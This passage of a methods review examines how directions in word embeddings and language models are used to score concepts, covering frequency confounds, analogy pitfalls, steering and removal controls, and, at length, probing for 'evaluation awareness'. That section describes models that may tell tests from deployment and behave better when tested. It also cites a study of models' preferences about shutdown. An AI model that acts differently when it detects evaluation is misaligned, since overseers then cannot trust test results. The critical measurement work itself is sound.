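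The proposed explanation is that Black names end up closer to unpleasant words in areas where fewer Black people live because the names are rarer on Twitter there, regardless of how people talk about the individuals who have them. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so common words tend to lie near positive words in an embedding and rare words near negative ones. The share of Black residents explains more than half of the variation in the share of Black names.

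This could also explain why three of the five relations have an unexpected sign. Areas with more racial resentment, opposition to affirmative action and segregation had lower anti-Black scores. If the score mainly measures how rare Black names are, these areas may have scored lower because they have more Black residents.

The conclusion that name frequency explains every relation is somewhat too strong. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 whether the analysis uses the standard controls or the control for names, but it is significant only with the standard controls. With 214 areas, a non-significant coefficient of 0.10 or −0.12 does not rule out a modest relation. The name control could also remove some real bias if prejudice makes people mention Black names less often. The drop for implicit bias, from 0.23 to 0.06, is much more convincing.

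van Loon and colleagues did not train on shuffled tweets, so their evidence for the mechanism is indirect. They recommend that researchers control for the frequency of the anchor words, or use embeddings designed to ignore frequency. They also cite a 2021 study by Wolfe and Caliskan, which found that bias scores for minority names in language models were strongly related to the names' frequency. The problem may therefore not be limited to static embeddings.

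### Laws of meaning change

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained a separate embedding for each decade of historical text in English, German, French and Chinese. They rotated the embeddings to line them up, then measured how far each word moved from one decade to the next. They proposed two laws. The law of conformity is that common words change more slowly than rare ones. The law of innovation is that, among equally common words, those with more meanings change faster. Frequency and number of meanings together explained 48% to 88% of the variation in rates of change.

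They measured change by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine between a word's vectors in two decades. This is not a projection ranking, because it doesn't project all the words onto a single direction. But if the vectors have length 1, cosine distance is 1 minus the projection of the later vector onto the earlier one, so each word in effect has its own direction. Frequency can affect these vectors too, so the same kind of control applies. A researcher can remove real change from the text, keep the frequencies, and check whether the law still appears.

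*Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) took ten million five-word sequences from Google Books' English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and shuffled them between decades. Words kept their normal contexts, but every decade now contained the same mixture of old and new uses, so no word could change its meaning from one decade to the next.

The table compares the real and shuffled decades. Prototypicality is how typical a word is of its category, as "robin" is of birds. An earlier study led by Dubossarsky proposed a law that prototypical words change less.

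| Result | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variance explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Variance explained by frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% |
| Variance explained by frequency and prototypicality | 65% | 60% |
| Variance explained by frequency, uncompressed vectors | 8% | 0% |

Average measured change was lower in the shuffled decades, so the method did detect some real change. But measured change was related to word frequency almost as strongly in the shuffled decades, which contained no real change, as in the original ones.

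Random sampling alone makes words appear to move. Let x and y be vectors of length 1 for the same word, from independent samples of text with no change in meaning. Dubossarsky and colleagues calculate the average of |x − y|² both as twice the sum of the variances of the coordinates and as 2 minus twice the average cosine. The average cosine distance therefore equals the sum of the variances, which is above zero whenever the vectors vary between samples.

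The vectors of rare words vary more because they are computed from fewer examples. Suppose a word has only two possible neighbours, both equally likely, and its vector counts how often each occurs. If each sample contains one neighbour, the vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the average distance between two samples is 0.5. The average falls to 0.27 with two neighbours per sample and to about 0.01 with 100. The word seems to change less as it becomes more common, although its meaning is constant.

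Dubossarsky and colleagues prove this relation for vectors of raw counts. In 30 samples, all from 1999, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.915 with raw counts. It weakened to −0.295 when each entry instead compared how often two words occurred together with how often they would by chance. Compressing these vectors to 300 dimensions, as Hamilton and colleagues had done, strengthened the correlation to −0.793, because compression distorts rare words more than common ones.

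The uncompressed vectors provide the best evidence that a small part of the law of conformity is real, since frequency explained 8% of the variance in the real decades and none in the shuffled ones. The evidence for the law of innovation is weaker, since with compressed vectors, adding the number of meanings raised the explained variance by only one percentage point in the real decades but by four in the shuffled ones. For prototypicality, Dubossarsky and colleagues point to the gap between 65% and 60% as a remaining effect, but prototypicality's own coefficient hardly differed (0.22 against 0.21).

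In a 2018 revision of their paper, Hamilton and colleagues accepted that frequency distorts results from compressed vectors. They switched to word2vec, kept both laws and dropped the estimate of 48% to 88%. The switch does not rule out distortion from frequency, because Dubossarsky and colleagues had found similar results for word2vec in the 1999 samples.

Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, provides stronger support for the law of conformity. Training the same algorithm twice on the same text gives different vectors, so Rettenmeier averaged several runs to reduce this noise. The real and control texts then gave clearly different results, and the law held. The control texts are still essential because averaging can't remove the noise from having few examples of a rare word.

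*Words are Malleable* (2017) found the law of conformity in a comparison of Labour and Conservative speeches from Margaret Thatcher's time as British prime minister, where rarer words differed more between the parties. Sampling noise would produce the same pattern, so this finding alone does not show that the law applies to political differences as well as to history.

Embeddings may still detect changes in meaning despite the doubts about these laws. *A Wind of Change* (2019) compared automatic change scores with human ratings on two datasets. On one, the correlation was 0.82 with the real texts and 0.18 after shuffling sentences between periods, as one would expect if the scores measured real change. On the other, which compares word use in different domains, the correlation stayed about the same after shuffling. The human ratings in that dataset correlated with word frequency in a collection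 of cooking texts (−0.51). Reducing every rated word to about 50 occurrences in each text collection lowered the correlation after shuffling, which suggests that frequency had produced part of that correlation.

### Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor

To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X", the standard method looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, doctor).

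Most software excludes the three input words from the possible answers. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) removed this restriction and repeated well-known queries on the Google News embedding.

| Query | Answer with input words excluded | Answer with input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : X | nurse | doctor |
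| man : computer programmer :: woman : X | homemaker | computer programmer |

Under the formula, "doctor" usually wins when it is allowed because its cosine with itself is 1. "Nurse" can score higher only if its gender score is more female than that of "doctor" by more than 1 − cos(nurse, doctor). If that cosine were 0.6, the gap would have to exceed 0.4. When "doctor" is excluded, "nurse" no longer needs this gap to win. The software then has to return another word even if the embedding has no gender bias, and a reader could take that word for a stereotype.

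The restriction makes sense for analogies with one correct answer that differs from the inputs. On a standard test of such analogies, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% without it, often because the method returned answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". But this means much of the method's success depends on the restriction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the standard method for the homemaker analogy in their title, but a different one to generate lists of analogies. The second method scores pairs of nearby words by how closely the direction of their difference matches that of the difference between "she" and "he". A word paired with itself has no difference and scores zero, so this method can't return "doctor" for "doctor" either.

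The answer from this second method depends on how many of the most common words it searches. For "man is to doctor as woman is to X", Nissim and colleagues got "nurse" when they searched the 25,000 most common words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. Bolukbasi and colleagues had searched 50,000 words, which excluded "gynecologist", number 51,839. Requiring X to be closer to "doctor" changed the answer for the 25,000 most common words from "nurse" to "doctors".

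Researchers' expectations can also influence which analogies they report. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge which analogies were stereotypes, and their questionnaire gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example. In a 2019 paper, Manzini and colleagues reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally run the query the wrong way round and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They confirmed the mistake to Nissim and colleagues and corrected the query in later versions.

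Some of the new examples were no more reliable. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce them with the standard method, the input word ranked above the reported answer in five of the six analogies in the second version. In the third version, one reported answer, "warzone", had an average rank of 7,172. Manzini and colleagues did not make clear which method they used, so the exact ranks may differ from theirs. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they consider analogies a poor way to measure them.

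## Does the score describe the model or the prompt behind the direction?

Researchers also use directions to rank whole models. They build a direction for the same concept in each model, measure how well it separates two groups of test prompts, and treat the result as a property of the model. Several groups have done this for "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). This ability matters because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. But the ranking can change completely when researchers reword the prompts that define the direction.

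### Two studies with opposite trends

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They took 203 short questions from earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, each with a choice of answers. At every layer, they built a difference-in-means direction from the "testing" and "deployment" versions. They projected 400 other prompts onto it, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and averaged over the tokens in each prompt. A model's score was its AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer:

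score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|.

Chaudhary and colleagues described the rise in scores with model size as a power law, meaning that the score is proportional to size raised to a fixed power, and proposed using it to forecast the awareness of larger models. Noël puts the correlation between the score and the logarithm of size at 0.60. This is a moderate trend and a weak basis for a forecast, since size accounts for 36% of the variation in scores.

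They also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, and cited reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions during training. The abstract of their forum post, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, still describes the project as a study of the Qwen and LLaMA families. Dropping a family because its results look anomalous weakens the case for a law that holds across families.

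*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same method to 11 models, including six from the Qwen 2.5 family. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. The Qwen models ranged from 0.690 to 0.792 without a clear trend. The highest value, 0.873, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Across all 11 models, the best AUROC correlates with the logarithm of size at about −0.55. Manek concludes only that no simple power law holds within these families.

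### The same tasks in 36 pairs of framings

Noël tested how much the trend depends on the wording of the prompts used to build the direction. The study paired each of six passages that present a task as part of an evaluation with each of six that present it as ordinary use, giving 36 pairs. Every pair surrounded the same task texts, so only the framing could produce a difference. Noël built a direction from each pair in four Qwen2.5 models and scored the directions on the 400 prompts from the earlier studies.

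This table gives the scores for three of the pairs. All three use the same evaluation framing, a trial that human supervisors are watching, and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| A service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
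| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The largest model ranks first with the agent framing and last with the app framing. The correlation of −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three scores differ by at most 0.002.

Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ran from −0.99 to +0.94, and it was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Thirty-six sets of random scores would spread about as widely, because the correlation between size and four random, normally distributed scores is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the range proves little by itself. It also means little that both published correlations fall within the range, although Noël uses this to answer the objection that the framings are unrealistically varied.

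Repeating the analysis on separate halves of the 400 prompts gives better evidence. The slopes of the 36 trends had a correlation of 0.78 between halves, which implies a reliability of 2 × 0.78/(1 + 0.78), or about 0.88, for the full set. The differences in trend between framings are therefore not mainly noise from the choice of test prompts. But both halves used the same four models, so a framing's trend might differ with other models.

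Noël also ran the 36 pairs on six Qwen3 models and on four OLMo-2 models from another developer. The correlations between score and model size ranged from −0.62 to 0.999 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to 0.995 in OLMo-2. They were positive for 67% of pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2, so a researcher who chose one pair at random would probably find that scores rise with size, but could find the opposite.

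The directions themselves also differ between pairs of framings. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Every one of these directions would still look almost perfectly reliable in a split-half check, because two directions built from the same pair on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995.

The split-half figure is so high because the tasks hardly matter. The direction from a single task has a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set, because each is in effect the difference between the same two fixed passages. Adding tasks is like measuring "she" minus "he" repeatedly instead of adding other gendered pairs. The ten gendered pairs in the earlier bias study had an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, slightly higher than the average for these framings.

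### Why more test items do not help

Noël used generalizability theory to measure the problem. Psychologists developed the theory for scores that depend on the conditions of measurement. A facet is a condition that could have been different. In an example from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, an investigator studying students' writing would accept any essay prompt and any rater, so the facets are prompts and raters. They are crossed because any prompt can go with any rater. In Noël's study, the models take the place of the students, and the facets are the framings and the test items.

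Changing the framing changes the ranking only if it changes some models' scores more than others', which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.15 with one framing, and the scores are reversed with another. Adding a thousand test items would make all four scores more precise, but the ranking would still depend on the framing.

For k framings and n sets of test items, the generalizability coefficient is

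Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models after averaging over all framings and items, σ²ₘf is the variance from the interaction of models with framings, σ²ₘᵢ is the variance from their interaction with items, and σ²ᵣ is the residual variance. The coefficient is near 1 if another choice of framings and items would rank the models similarly, and near 0 if the new ranking would be unrelated. A common standard is 0.80.

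Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance. This figure slightly overstates the problem for rankings, because the total includes effects that are the same for every model. The coefficient excludes those effects, but was still only 0.018 for a single framing.

With one framing and unlimited test items, the coefficient would rise only to 0.021. The formula then reduces to σ²ₘ/(σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf), so the variance from the interaction between models and framings must be about 47 times the variance between models. Adding framings shrinks that term, and with unlimited framings the coefficient would reach 0.541, still below 0.80 because the interaction between models and test items remains.

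Noël's recommendation of about nine framings assumes that the models really differ by as much as their published scores do. That is generous, because the published scores span 0.102, while the averages over the 36 framings span only 0.023. The assumption may be reasonable for other model families. In OLMo-2, ten framings were required based on the measured variances.

Kendall's W, a simpler calculation, leads to the same conclusion. It ranges from 0 for no agreement among rankings to 1 for identical rankings. For the four models ranked by 36 framings, W was 0.066, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.04 between pairs of rankings.

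Four models are too few to give the exact percentages much weight. Models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, with coefficients of 0.067 and 0.263. Noël reports no confidence intervals for these coefficients. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports one for a safety ranking of five models across several benchmarks and kinds of surrounding software. The ranking's coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which is consistent with almost any conclusion.

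The coefficient also depends on which models a study includes. When Noël added the SmolLM2 family, the coefficient for comparing families with one framing rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. Noël rejected the higher figure because all the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the difference between families may be a difference in size.

Scores that don't use directions can have the same problem. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, in five question formats. Among the five models with enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the 95th percentile of this share was 36.5%. Hung estimates that a stable preference profile would require about 38 formats.

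### Choices that the papers leave open

Even with the framing fixed, two researchers can follow the same published description and get different scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that fit the description. They differed in which layers entered the maximum, whether blank tokens counted towards the average, whether long prompts were cut short, and which characters marked the end of a line. In an analysis that included these versions, the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, changing only the line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

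Noël wrote all 12 versions, so they might vary more than real studies do. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide an independent comparison in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They used the same kind of direction on a subset of the same 400 prompts, and four of their model sizes also appear in Manek's study. The table gives the best AUROC over all layers. "Instruct" models have had extra training to follow instructions.

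| Model | Manek | Nayan and colleagues, base | Nayan and colleagues, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.755 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.770 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.757 | 0.696 |

For Llama, Manek's values almost match those for the instruct versions. For Gemma, the AUROC falls with size in Manek's study but rises in the other study, whichever version one compares. The cause is unclear, but any claim about how awareness changes with size in Gemma 2 depends on which study's procedure one trusts.

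Two other studies found similar effects. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates (the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply) on one 20-billion-parameter model, and the default template gave a much higher peak than the others. They took this as a reason to use the developers' own templates, but it also means the score depends on text around the question. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the last token's vector separated test prompts from ordinary ones only in the earliest layers of a 49-billion-parameter model. With vectors averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated them too.

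Processing choices and the selection of models may explain the two opposite trends better than wording does. Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, but Manek's group and Chaudhary's group both built their directions from the same 203 questions, published by Nguyen and colleagues. The two groups tested different sets of models. More than half of Manek's came from the Qwen family, which Chaudhary's group excluded. Noël's experiment shows that wording can reverse such a trend, but not that it did so here.

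### What the test prompts give away

The two groups in the 400 test prompts differ in format and vocabulary, because one consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. This flaw affects every study that uses the prompts. To measure how well vocabulary alone distinguishes the groups, Noël trained a classifier on only the words in each prompt, ignoring their order. On prompts held out from training, its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.515 after shuffling the labels and 0.595 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use.

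A direction could therefore score well by detecting multiple-choice questions, whether or not the model represents being tested. The word classifier's result doesn't show that counting words works better than a direction in the model, because the classifier learned from the labels of these prompts and the direction did not.

The vocabulary of the prompts may also explain part of Manek's main finding. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer with the highest AUROC was late in small models and earlier in large ones. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the context of a prompt more abstractly. But in the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, AUROC peaked at a relative depth of 0.021, or one layer out of 48. A model has combined very little information from different words by that layer, so the signal there probably reflects the words themselves.

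The position of the peak is also very imprecise. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% at most, because several layers had nearly the same AUROC. The peak may still shift with model size, but a single best layer per model is not enough to show that it does.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the effects of format and context. She trained linear probes on one Llama model to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests, then had a language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect. The probe also classed none of the conversational prompts from a test dataset as tests.

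When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of format and context, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test prompts. She concludes that a probe can learn the context once the format no longer predicts it. But all the user requests came from one collection and all the conversational test prompts from another, so the probe may instead have learned to recognise the collections.

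Nayan and colleagues argue that the signal does not depend on surface format. They altered the test prompts in three ways and found that the best AUROC in ten Gemma models changed by only 0.004 to 0.021 on average. But each change added the same text to every prompt, such as a request for a particular answer format or a statement that the assistant is being tested, and multiple-choice questions stayed multiple-choice. If the added text shifts all the projections by about the same amount, the ranking barely changes, so the test could not reveal reliance on the original format.

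They also trained a probe on the original prompts of one Gemma model, and its AUROC stayed above 0.98 on altered versions of held-out prompts. Counting words separates the original prompts just as well, so this result is not evidence that the probe detects a representation of testing rather than one of vocabulary.

### A control for directions built on other data

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't transfer directly to these studies, because the direction comes from the 203 questions and doesn't depend on the labels of the 400 test prompts. Noël instead randomised the labels that give the direction its meaning.

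Each question appears twice, once with the answer that fits a test and once with the answer that fits deployment. Noël used the shuffle for paired examples, which randomly swaps the two versions of a question and so flips the sign of their difference. The questions, layers, test prompts and rule of keeping the best layer stay the same. Noël repeated this 200 times for each of four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code can format the prompts in two ways and does not record which produced the published scores, so Noël ran the control with both.

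These "content-free" control directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published score, depending on the model and the format. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the control average of 0.148 with one format, but almost the same as the average of 0.206 with the other. No model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the control average with both formats.

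Like the shuffled directions described earlier, directions made by flipping signs still contain some of the concept, though probably only a little here. Noël found that the difference for a single question had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction, and an average with random signs should overlap with it about as little. The same control would work badly for Noël's own framings because every task gives nearly the same difference. Random signs would mostly change the length of the average, so the control would often be the real direction or its reverse.

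Noël also applied the floor comparison to refusal directions, which separate harmful from harmless instructions. Only 3 of 11 model-concept combinations beat the control by two standard deviations. The refusal directions had AUROCs near the maximum of 1, so they had little room to exceed a high baseline. Failing the comparison is therefore weak evidence of a problem with these directions.

### What the criticism leaves standing

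The rising trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best of many layers raises the score of any direction, so Noël estimated this gain for each model and subtracted it. The correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. With 15 independent models, the corrected correlation would have a p-value of about 0.03, but models from the same family are not really independent.

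This test was easy to pass because the estimated gain, which was 30% of the score in the median model, hardly changed with size, so subtracting it could not have removed much of the trend. The sign-flip control and the alternative framings would be harder tests, but they require running all 15 models again. Noël's main results come from Qwen2.5, which is not among the families in the original analysis. The rising trend in Chaudhary's models might still hold under most framings, as it did in OLMo-2.

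Noël also found that two of the released score files seem to have layers and test items swapped. The sign of one published trend depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël contacted both groups about this but reports no reply. The forum post by Chaudhary and colleagues does not address the criticism. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, published in the same month as Noël's paper, still cites the scaling claim as a reason to expect the problem to persist.

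Models may still represent being tested, and Noël does not claim otherwise. Some evidence suggests that directions detect more than format. Nayan and colleagues built directions from other data and tested them on Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and context separately. The best AUROCs in ten Gemma models were between 0.63 and 0.75, but these were the highest values from dozens of layers, and the study gives no random baseline for them.

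Comparisons between models are less well supported. Nayan and colleagues also asked models directly whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. Across their models, the rank correlation between success at this task and the AUROC of the internal direction was −0.11 and not significant. Manek's results show the same mismatch in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had the highest AUROC of all 11 models but was right only 51% of the time when asked to classify the same prompts.

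## Does changing the model along a direction validate the ranking?

Changing a model's hidden states along a direction can show that the direction affects the output, but the usual experiments do not test whether the order of items along it means anything. Researchers often treat this kind of intervention as the decisive test of a direction, because a correlation with labels can arise for many reasons unrelated to how the model works. If adding a "truthfulness" direction makes a model more truthful, they conclude that the direction is real. For a ranking to be valid, items further along the direction must also have more of the concept.

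### Steering and removal

Steering adds a multiple of the direction u to the hidden state h. Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along u.

Steering: h′ = h + a·u

Removal: h′ = h − (h · u)u

Steering with a fixed strength a shifts every item equally, so the experiment never uses their order. Removing the direction sets every projection to zero, so all the items tie.

The five words from the first section show why a successful intervention is little evidence for the ranking along a direction. Suppose a model recommends jobs and scores each one by adding the word's two coordinates. Pilot scores 10, nurse 7, teacher 6, judge 5 and poet 3. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises every score by 1, and so does adding (0, 1). Both directions steer the model equally well, yet the rankings along them have a correlation of 0, and neither matches the order of the scores.

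Removing a direction affects some items more than others, but if the output is a linear function of the hidden state, each item's output changes in proportion to its projection onto that direction. The sizes of the changes therefore automatically match the ranking along any direction that affects the output. For example, removing (1, 0) lowers the score by 6 for pilot, 5 for judge, 3 for teacher, 2 for nurse and 1 for poet, which is the order along (1, 0). Removing (0, 1) instead lowers the scores by amounts that follow the order along (0, 1).

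### Random directions as a control for removal

Removing any part of a hidden state could damage the model, so researchers compare the effect with that of removing random directions. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed its direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this many times. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

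Elazar and colleagues also tried removing information about the random word labels of Hewitt and Liang. This significantly harmed word prediction too, though less steeply than removing the real property did. They attribute the harm to the loss of information about which word is which. Performance can therefore drop even when the removed "concept" is made up.

The original removal method does not always pass the random-direction control. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of three cases. This did not happen with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes the differences between class means, and LEACE computes in one step what to remove so that no linear probe can find the property. Models altered by these two methods also recovered better when explicitly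 given the removed property.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared removing a concept's direction with removing ten random directions, for 17 concepts in 29 models. The concepts included deception, formality and sentiment, and each concept's direction was a difference in means. Henry measured how far apart sentences with and without the concept were at the model's last layer, relative to their spread. Removing the concept's direction reduced this separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions.

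The median ratio between the two reductions was 2,552, but this number mostly reflects the size of the hidden state. In d dimensions, removing a random direction removes about 1/d of the squared distance between two group means. If the concept's direction always removed 66.3%, the ratio would be about 660 in 1,000 dimensions and 2,650 in 4,000. Henry found the same pattern in the data, where doubling a model's width roughly doubled the ratio. The paper's first version reported a median of 377 and treated increases in the ratio as evidence about how models encode concepts. The revised version withdraws that interpretation.

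Henry relies instead on the fact that the concept's direction beat all ten random ones in each of 472 cases. But the analysis left out 21 cases in which removing the concept's direction did not reduce the separation. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 96%, which is still high.

It is also easy for these directions to beat a random one. Removing the difference in means from a layer makes the two group means coincide there, whatever the groups are. In many cases Henry removes the direction at one layer and measures the result at another, so the reduction is not guaranteed to be complete, but a direction built from an arbitrary contrast would have much the same advantage over a random one. Human raters found that for three of the concepts, including deception, many of the contrasting sentences expressed the concept's opposite instead of merely lacking it. The directions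 for these concepts still worked in the experiments, so we can't tell from the result which contrast a direction represents. The result also concerns only separation inside the model, because Henry did not test whether removal changed what the models wrote.

### Removing one direction may not remove the information

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a model can still depend on a concept when removing a direction for it has no effect on the output, because the information often survives. In Jiang's example, a hidden state stores a value y twice, as (y, y). A probe that reads the first coordinate has the direction (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The output collapses if the model was using the first coordinate and stays the same if it was using the second, but y is still available in both cases.

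Jiang tested this on small networks trained on three formal tasks, including tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity) and how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a transformer's task accuracy by almost a third, although the new probe was still perfectly accurate.

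The choice of direction matters. In the (y, y) example, the difference in means points along (1, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0), so y can no longer be recovered. Henry reports a similar case in GPT-2, where removing one difference-in-means direction lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.995 to 0.64. In a Gemma model, the same procedure left the AUROC at 0.95, probably because the direction was poorly estimated. Estimates from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.76.

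Jiang then removed probe directions repeatedly, as in *Amnesic Probing*, and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size. On parity and on tracking the order of shuffled objects, removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing many directions eliminated 78% to 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 4%. The models therefore depended on information that had seemed unimportant when only one direction was removed.

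The effect of removing many directions should be compared with the effect of removing the same number of random ones. In the bracket task, removing 100 of a transformer's 128 dimensions eliminated 93% of its above-chance accuracy, but removing 100 random dimensions eliminated 59%. With 32 dimensions, the figures were 83% and 4%, a much clearer difference. Even the large removals were often incomplete. For example, a new probe for parity in one network still scored 86% after 100 removals. In one run with a different network, removing 23 directions reduced the probe to chance, but the model still solved the task, so information can be readable without being needed for the task.

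The layer where the probe is most accurate also may not be the layer where removing the direction has the largest effect. In a Pythia model trained on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at the last of 12 layers, but removal did the most damage four layers earlier. If a researcher ranks items at the layer with the highest AUROC and intervenes at the layer with the largest effect, the ranking and the intervention use different directions.

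### Random directions can steer

When steering along a direction is compared with steering along random directions, each has to disrupt the model by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could seem more effective just because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker measure how much steering along each direction changes the model's next-token probabilities on neutral, unrelated sentences, then adjust the steering strength until this change reaches a fixed value.

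They used this control when they steered three models towards saying "I don't know". The table shows how much the share of such answers rose, in percentage points. "Uncertain" errors are wrong answers that the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, and "confident" errors are those it repeated in at least four.

| Direction and type of error | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
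| Difference in means, uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Difference in means, confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Random direction, uncertain errors | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The difference in means had a much larger effect than the random direction. But when the researchers pushed harder, the random direction also moved uncertain answers far more than confident ones, so the contrast between uncertain and confident errors is not specific to the difference in means. Uncertain answers seem to change under almost any push. Without the control, the contrast would have looked like evidence that the difference in means measures what the model knows. The control was a single random direction, so it gives little idea of how much the effects of random directions vary.

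Random directions become much more effective if the strength can change with the context. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replace the fixed strength a with a value computed from the hidden state:

h′ = h + (c · [h, 1])u.

Here [h, 1] is the hidden state with a 1 added at the end, and c is a list of weights trained on ten prompts with the desired responses. The direction u can come from a probe or be random. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over 11 steering tasks.

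| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | Varies with context | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random | Varies with context | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| From a probe | Fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |

On average, the probe directions did better than random directions under both methods. But when the strength varied, random directions were competitive on six of the 11 tasks, including step-by-step mathematics, writing C++ code and translation. In the Qwen model, random directions with varying strength had a higher average than probe directions with fixed strength.

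Training probably put the useful information into c. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions each, so c contains about 131,000 trained numbers. These weights can determine when to push and how hard, and later layers can respond to a signal in an arbitrary direction. Success with a trained strength is therefore weak evidence about the direction itself. The fixed-strength rows are a fairer test, and random directions clearly fail it.

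Hsu and colleagues also used the same kinds of random direction as concept detectors, training a simple classifier on the projection. In the Qwen model, these detectors were 66% accurate averaged over layers and 92% accurate at the best layer for each task, compared with 50% for guessing. With about 100 test prompts, guessing would rarely score above 65% even at the best of 28 layers. A random direction can therefore pass tests of both detection and steering, at least when the researcher chooses the layer and trains the steering strength.

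### Reading and steering favour different directions

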